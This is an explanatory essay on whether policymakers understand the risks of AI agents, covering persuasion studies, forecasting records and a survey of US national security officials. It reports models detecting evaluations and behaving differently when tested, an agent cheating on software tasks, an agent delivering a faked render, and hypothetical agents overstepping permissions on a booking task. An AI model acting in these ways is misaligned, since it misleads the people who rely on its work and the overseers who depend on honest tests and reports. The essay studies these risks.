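# Whether policymakers understand the risks of rapidly advancing AI agents

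## What AI agents can do and which risks follow

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. Agents write and test software, search the web, fill in forms and produce finished documents, and the most capable work for days at a time. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, started from the observation that basic questions, such as who develops the most influential agents and where people use them, had no clear answers.

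Policymakers have to make decisions about AI agents. "Policymakers" here means anyone who makes, drafts or enforces public decisions: legislators, ministers, senior officials, regulators, military leaders and their staff. Much of what they need to understand concerns three abilities of AI systems. Strategic ability means being able to plan ahead while modelling what others know and will do, including to mislead them. Persuasive ability means being able to change people's beliefs or behaviour through what the system says. Inventive ability means being able to find results, designs, proofs or software flaws that people had not found.

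### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Chatbots and agents are both built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a fitting response to the text it receives. Suppose someone wants a train to Edinburgh on Friday that arrives before noon and costs less than £60. A chatbot answers, perhaps suggesting a departure and a booking site. The person then visits the site, compares fares and pays. If the answer was wrong, the person will probably notice before paying.

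An agent can buy a train ticket for someone who sets a noon deadline and a £60 limit, because developers have connected the model to other parts. Tools let it open web pages, click, type and read a calendar. The model produces a short plan and a first command, such as opening the rail company's website. The surrounding software, called a scaffold, runs the command and returns the result to the model, often as a screenshot. The model uses that result to choose the next command, and the loop repeats through the timetable, fare page and checkout until the ticket is in the person's inbox. A memory of earlier steps lets the agent apply the deadline and price limit even forty steps later. Permissions determine whether the agent may log in to the person's accounts, use a stored card, or pay without asking for approval.

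If the cheap morning train has sold out, the agent might buy two separate tickets with a six-minute connection, buy a non-refundable fare, or log in to the person's work account to get a corporate discount. Each step serves the stated goal, but the person would have ruled out at least one of them if asked. Nobody reviews these steps unless the agent's permissions require it to pause. The German research centre DFKI says more generally that people have less control over what agents do, so unreliability that would be a nuisance in a chatbot can become a major problem.

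Agents become harder to oversee as they work for longer and in greater numbers. Anthropic's description of one current model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, includes engineering work that runs for days and a lead agent that coordinates hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. No supervisor could follow all of that work step by step. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight."

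### The official account of the risks

Bengio chairs the nearest thing to an agreed international statement on the subject. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, started a recurring scientific assessment, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They make no policy recommendations. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

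- **Malicious use:** fraud, blackmail and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable behaviour, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- **Systemic risks:** disruption of labour markets, and damage to people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

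The risks from AI agents can be grouped into four routes to harm. The first is misuse by someone with bad intentions. The second is an accident, in which a mistake occurs during a legitimate task while nobody is watching. The third is loss of control, in which people find that they can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. The fourth is a gradual handover of decisions, which people may not notice because they delegate a little more and check a little less each month, until human approval is a formality. Bengio and colleagues come closest to describing this handover when they discuss automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny.

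Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their own assessment illustrates the difficulty. Its evidence stops in December 2025, when they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also judged that AI-generated content was about as effective as human writing at changing people's minds in experiments, but that judgement was outdated within a year.

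### Strategic ability

Companies test models before release in staged situations, some of which give the model a chance to misbehave. Good behavior in these tests is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

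Anthropic has tried to measure this with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. Investigators used them to examine transcripts from automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards, for vetted organisations) reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, takes these figures from Anthropic's system card, its published safety assessment.

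The criticism is fair. A score of 6 means that awareness of the test had some effect, but the score doesn't measure what changed, in which direction, or by how much. A model might behave better under test, or merely remark that the scenario looks artificial. As cheema argues, a reader of the system card cannot tell how far to discount the other safety results. The 43% therefore measures how uncertain the tests have become, not the rate of deception.

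METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on a set of software tasks more often than any other publicly available model tested with the same set-up, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but worried that future models might conceal it better.

In a plainer case, the client for a commissioned architecture project asked for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly depicted was a malformed, untextured block. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which shows the two side by side, calls the render faked. A client who opened only the picture would have taken it for a render of the model,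 whether or not GPT-5.5 in any way represented that likely mistake, which the files cannot establish.

Researchers worry more about loss of control than about ordinary accidents, because people rely on tests and reports to correct AI systems, and both can mislead them if a system behaves well only when observed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

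### Persuasive ability

Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. Across 707 issues, the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

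Giving the model personal information about the participant, so that it could tailor its arguments, added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Larger models persuaded somewhat better, with an estimated gain of 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more, raising the effect by as much as 51%, as did the instructions given to the model, which raised it by up to 27%. In one variant, a second model scored a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn and picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind. With that addition, a small open model of the kind that can run on a laptop matched or beat a much larger commercial one, so a rule that covered only the biggest models would miss a small model that is just as persuasive.

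The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive but less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, the share of its claims that a fact-checking system rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model explicitly told to fabricate made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a side effect of making more claims, not the reason people were persuaded.

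*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for cash prizes. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over a control conversation, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

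Much of the AI systems' advantage over human debaters came from speed. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and pace, their lead over debaters who had trained against them disappeared.

When researchers went back to participants five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. Participants were also paid volunteers who stayed in conversation for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. The results therefore give only weak support to the idea that a chatbot can permanently change a population's politics. They give much stronger support to a narrower worry about decisions people make on the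 spot, such as a payment, a signature or an approval.

The most obvious risk is misuse. Fraudsters and covert influence campaigns have always needed human staff to hold conversations, and AI removes that limit. Influence could also become concentrated in the companies that supply the models, since they can decide which positions their systems argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility, closer to loss of control, that a system with misaligned objectives might sway the people who audit it. Their participants would have been poor auditors, because their sense that their partner had lied or made things up bore almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

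### Inventive ability

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement for its November 2026 models, lists two open problems in black-hole physics that the models solved in testing and three working electronic devices that they designed from scratch. The models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which meant rewriting every step so that a computer could check it. The theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Formalising such a long proof takes an enormous amount of exact work, and the result shows how much of that work the models can do in little more than a day. The black-hole results are better evidence that the models can discover something new, because Andrew Wiles had already proved Fermat's theorem in the 1990s.

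AI agents can find vulnerabilities in software, which are errors that let an outsider do something the programmer never intended, such as read private files. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a newer test of rediscovering already catalogued flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier. Researchers test agents on known flaws because they can check the answers, but the skill carries over to code that nobody has examined.

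Defenders can repair the software flaws they find, but attackers who find them first can use them to break in. Criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will gain more. Anthropic faces this dilemma with Fable. It blocks many cybersecurity requests or passes them to weaker models, but since Fable 5.1 it has let ordinary users search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do.

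Defenders have fewer options in biology than in cybersecurity. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Misuse is the main route to harm in both fields, but accidents are also possible, at least in software. An agent that can find a security flaw may exploit it if that is the shortest way to finish an innocent task.

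### How fast agents are improving

The results so far come from separate tests, many of them new, so it is hard to see a trend. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does show one. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms, including product designs, animations, floor plans, data analyses and small games. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

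In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. Many submissions had basic failures, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for its closest rivals in the same table.

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety, which helped to build the index, gave agents a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 a project, not far below what the median client had paid a person. Anyone who uses agents can give them the same setup, so whether the gains come from models or tools matters less for judging the consequences than for forecasting,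 where a one-off improvement in tools should not be expected to repeat.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the index any work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or physical labour, and any work whose success shows only later, so a perfect score would not mean that agents could do every remote job. The index also does not record how an agent behaved while producing the work, so it does not directly measure deception, persuasion or danger. The same models look less capable in other tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six of them on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

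The index does show how the gradual handover of decisions could happen. Clients check everything when an agent fails 97 times in 100. Once it succeeds four times in ten and its failures look increasingly like successes, checking takes more work and seems less necessary. The natural way to save that work is to have another AI system do the checking. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. Catching the fake bathroom required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, but the automated judge could not reliably operate the software.

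## What understanding means and how it can be judged

A policymaker can know that AI agents carry risks without knowing how those risks arise, how likely they are or what to do about them. Four tests help separate these kinds of understanding. Awareness means knowing of a risk. Accuracy means knowing how it works and what current systems can do. Calibration means judging well how fast agents are advancing and how likely the risks are. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten happen. Readiness means being able to act on a warning.

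Policymakers can pass one test of understanding and fail the next. A member of parliament may have heard that AI models can behave better in tests than in real use, but take this to mean that chatbots sometimes get facts wrong. The member is aware of the risk but misunderstands it, and will probably ask companies for higher scores on the tests that models can recognise. A regulator may correctly understand how agents work and know the best one's score on the Remote Labor Index, but draft a five-year rule as though that score would stay the same. The score rose from 2.5% to 41% in thirteen months, so the regulator's expectations are poorly calibrated. A minister may expect rapid progress but be unprepared when a company calls on a Friday night to report that an agent has obtained government passwords. Someone in government has to know who may order the agent off the network, which records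 to keep and which departments to call.

Readiness doesn't require worry. An official who thinks the call is unlikely to come can still keep the list of phone numbers up to date, while a department full of alarmed people may not have a list.

### Alarm, doubt and misperception

How worried a policymaker sounds is poor evidence of what they know. Someone who announces that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) will arrive in 2027 may be repeating a headline, while someone who rejects that date may have read the forecast and found a doubtful assumption in it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 because AI systems will take over AI research, but he called many of the objections "quite interesting and compelling".

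Being right doesn't prove understanding. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. Military officials generally disagreed, and Vansittart was right. But the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *War and Misperception* (1988), found no clear sign that Vansittart had reasoned better or had more evidence. Vansittart's explanation was that he "knew the Germans better". In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis had similarly argued that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted ambiguous news about the Nazis into their existing views, but Churchill's happened to be correct.

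Jervis studied such cases because leaders act on their image of the world, which may be wrong. They also tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in their theory. As a result, leaders have both overestimated and underestimated other states' hostility, and both errors have led to war. Before the Second World War, few people expected Germany's fast armoured attacks to defeat France, while many greatly overestimated what strategic bombing could do. An official today could likewise underestimate what AI agents can do in one field and overestimate it in another.

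The 1968 article also helps to explain why some errors are harder to correct than others. A leader may lack a concept, know it but think that nothing real fits it, or accept that it is real but not see that it applies to the case at hand. British and French leaders in the 1930s knew that a leader like Napoleon could arise, but did not think that Hitler was one. Jervis expected a missing concept to be the hardest to correct. In the case of AI agents, an official who has never met the idea that a model may behave differently when tested needs an explanation, one who regards the idea as science fiction needs to see a real example, and one who accepts it in principle but doubts that current agents do it needs recent test results.

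### Experts as the standard

Policymakers' beliefs are hard to judge against expert opinion, the obvious standard, because AI experts disagree at least as much as cold war analysts did in the 1980s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found then that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

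Some of them may not know the arguments. Field (2025) investigated this possibility in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

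Only 21% of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among participants who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concluded that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

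The data fit that conclusion about as well as they fit the possibility that concern leads to familiarity. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read the safety literature. The safety researchers in the sample were both familiar and concerned, which alone would produce some of the correlation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other.

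Field also ran a small experiment. Participants read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for low concern, the warnings should have had more effect, although one short passage is a weak treatment and only 87 people reached this stage. The study also suggests that testing officials on jargon could underestimate their understanding. About half of the participants agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, even though most did not know the term.

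*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method to find out what experts believe once they have heard one another's reasons. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds covering 24 risks. They came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

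The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and organisations took no further measures against them. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, persuasion and cyberattack. It fell to 12% in a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards. These numbers are averages of the experts' beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues point out, and nobody has checked them against events.

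Expert risk estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy, so experts could have different disasters in mind and still give the same rating. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. One official may quote "one in five" and another "one in a thousand", and both may be citing experts correctly. The Delphi experts also differed widely when asked to name their three greatest concerns. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists.

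This shows that policymakers are wrong if they claim either that no serious expert sees a danger or that experts have settled how great it is. It doesn't provide a number for scoring their understanding.

### Marking forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than odds of catastrophe, because they can be compared with what happened by the predicted date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

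| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
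| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

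Todd explains these errors by pointing out that progress tends to multiply a low score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. An official who sees the first rise may conclude that little has changed.

Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The boldest public claims have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks a dozen of the most prominent. Of the five that had come due by August, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd and the Ledger each chose which forecasts to score, so neither set is a random sample. Todd's five formal forecasts also all depended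 on the same pace of progress, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests of calibration.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly a well-informed view can change. The group's scenario *AI 2027* described an explosive acceleration of AI research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been slower, at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. At that point Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

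On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Under even the group's most aggressive model in August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

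The update is a serious reason to expect faster change, but it depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range and one guess, and the group warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. The update matters for judging policymakers partly because an official who quoted the group correctly in August was out of date three months later.

Other specialists expected a longer wait based on the same month's evidence. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in a conversation that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about how far AI can keep producing better AI when computing power and data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that this loop would bring extreme acceleration within three years. Erdil put the chance at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation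 was 2040. The view of Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, fell between theirs. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. Even Erdil agreed that the situation was serious enough to need a plan.

### Informed doubt about superintelligence

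A policymaker can also take AI very seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly, and think this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They start their analysis from such bottlenecks, asking how trials could become faster without becoming unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

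Kapoor and colleagues also test the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has advanced very fast. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is good evidence against simply extrapolating from test scores. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which concerns the pace of work inside a company, where people still choose the problems and agents do more and more of the rest. Both findings can be true for now, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests on newer models.

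Despite their doubts, they do not recommend waiting. They expect very capable models to become widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and failure. They call this resilience the most neglected defence. A regulator who shared their view could pass all four tests and still reject every forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

### Questions that have answers

Some questions about AI agents have answers that a policymaker can get right or wrong today, such as whether agents can find unknown flaws in software, whether a company has disclosed a particular incident, or whether a law requires it to report one. The correct answers may soon change. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded that in October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped training its frontier models, the most capable ones, on the live internet because of "significant risks". An official who relied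 on a briefing from that summer would have been wrong about this by the autumn.

Nobody can grade an estimate of the odds of catastrophe in the same way. Jervis pointed out that a judgement that an event is 90% likely may be sound even if the event doesn't happen. Ten years without a disaster would be compatible with an estimate of 5% and with one of 20%. But how an official arrived at the number can still be examined. As a way to do this, Jervis suggested in 1968 that leaders decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their beliefs. For example, an official who expects no loss of control before 2030 might say that one confirmed case of an agent copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal would change that view.

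## What US national security officials believe

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked 111 people with experience in national security more than 70 questions about advanced AI. They included former under secretaries, retired generals, diplomats, intelligence leaders and people who had worked in Congress. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results that September in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Few researchers have had access to such a group. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the four authors, said at the launch that her organisation had found these officials very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

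### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview and the rest online. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered participants $150. The respondents are a convenience sample of people IST could reach, rather than a random sample of everyone in national security.

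Some 87% of the participants were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Of these, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 17% in Congress or its support agencies. The others were academics, technologists and private-sector experts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not separate current from former officials, so the results cannot show whether those now making decisions think differently from those who have left.

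Of the respondents, 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities as part of their job. One would expect these officials to know the most about AI, so their colleagues probably share any gaps in their knowledge. However, officials who work in other areas, such as shipbuilding contracts, may not know what the respondents know.

The survey's origins may also have affected who took part. The Future of Life Institute, which supported it, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. That same month, the institute and IST launched the project behind the survey. IST's project page, *AI Risk Barometer*, starts from the premise that AI "is advancing faster than our ability to govern it". In the announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, Mariami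 Tkeshelashvili said that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about the risks. This doesn't make the answers wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to refine the questions. But people who share IST's premise were probably more willing to spend 50 minutes on the survey, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that they may have over-represented people who see AI as an important policy issue.

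### The threats they put first

IST asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make a biological or cyber weapon, was in the top three for 72% of them. Automated disinformation was next at 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI, both at 39%.

Misuse ranked first, as might be expected from people who spend their careers studying adversaries. But two in five chose the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which can happen without an adversary. One respondent worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI", about backups that AI had removed without anyone noticing, and about human skills that had declined. On the military questions, 62% ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns. Accidents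 came first in an optional section on nuclear weapons, which 42 people answered. Of these, 62% ranked faulty AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share ranked automation bias under time pressure that highly.

This group shows good awareness of the risks, and some respondents could also explain how a handover would happen. The exact rankings are less reliable because everyone saw the options in the same order, and people tend to favour options near the top of a list.

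Rankings can also make respondents seem less informed than they are. Some 87% of respondents thought that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6% ranked this among their top three threats. In its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST suggested that a lack of technical expertise might partly explain the mismatch. That is possible, but a respondent who understands that AI can piece together troop movements from public photographs may still think that a pandemic weapon is worse.

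It is harder to judge how well respondents understood AI's persuasive ability. About half (51%) rated AI-enabled information operations a high or critical threat to decision-making by national leaders, while 8% rated the threat low. When asked which operations worried them most, 60% chose AI systems that generate and adapt influence campaigns by themselves, faster than anyone can counter them, and 55% chose AI-generated intelligence reports that sway decisions in a crisis. The first concern is mainly about speed and volume, while the second, in which officials themselves can be targets, is closer to what the persuasion experiments found about decisions made on the spot. Neither answer shows whether respondents knew how much one conversation with a chatbot can change an opinion.

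### Forecasts of AGI and loss of control

IST defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all of them. Respondents named the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The median best guess for AGI was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said AI would never reach it.

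It is too early to judge the accuracy of these forecasts, but they are roughly in line with those of specialists. By November, specialists' central forecasts for roughly comparable milestones ranged from about 2028 to 2040. Respondents also allowed for being wrong, since the median year by which they were 90% sure AGI would arrive was 2040. Several said they had moved their forecasts earlier in recent months, as a well-calibrated person might after seeing faster progress than expected.

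According to the appendix on data cleaning, 17 respondents, about one in seven, gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% year that came before the 50% year. Two more gave all three years backwards, which looks like a mix-up. Some of the 17 may have been in a hurry. But calibration depends on being able to express uncertainty this way, and a sizeable minority of a very experienced group did not do so correctly.

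Respondents disagreed much more about loss of control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but a quarter of them put it at 15% or less and another quarter at 75% or more. The answers clustered towards the two ends, so few people held a view near the median. DiMolfetta (2026) sensibly counted people instead of quoting the median in the headline of a Nextgov/FCW news story, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*. Of those who answered, 87% put the chance at 10% or more.

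The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) described its own result less carefully. Its press release said that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. According to Mauro, lead author Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch and called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, which a median probability of one in three does not support. A congressional aide who read only the publicity would have been misled about what national security officials believe.

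The answers may vary partly because the question is ambiguous. "Outside human control" could describe an agent that escapes a test environment and runs until engineers shut it down, or a system that nobody can ever stop. The press release adds "with no way to regain it", but the survey report usually leaves this out.

The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had a milder outcome in mind. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 26% put the chance at 10% or more, even though this question covers a longer period and includes deliberate misuse. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. If respondents answered consistently, many of them expect that AI could well escape human control without killing people on that scale. They may also have answered each question by feel, without comparing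 the two.

These odds are not comparable to the Delphi experts' estimates, which used a much lower threshold for catastrophe and covered only the years up to 2030.

### The 61% figure

IST's most quoted finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. IST compared respondents' answers to the question about 10 million deaths with their answers to a second question, about how much catastrophic risk would be tolerable for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. 35% set the limit below 1%, and 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

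Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state this base in their report, but the press release leaves it out. The percentages they give correspond to the following numbers of people:

| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
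| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61% are therefore about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. The true share could be anywhere from 31% to 80%, depending on how many of the other 55 would also have put the risk above their limit if pressed.

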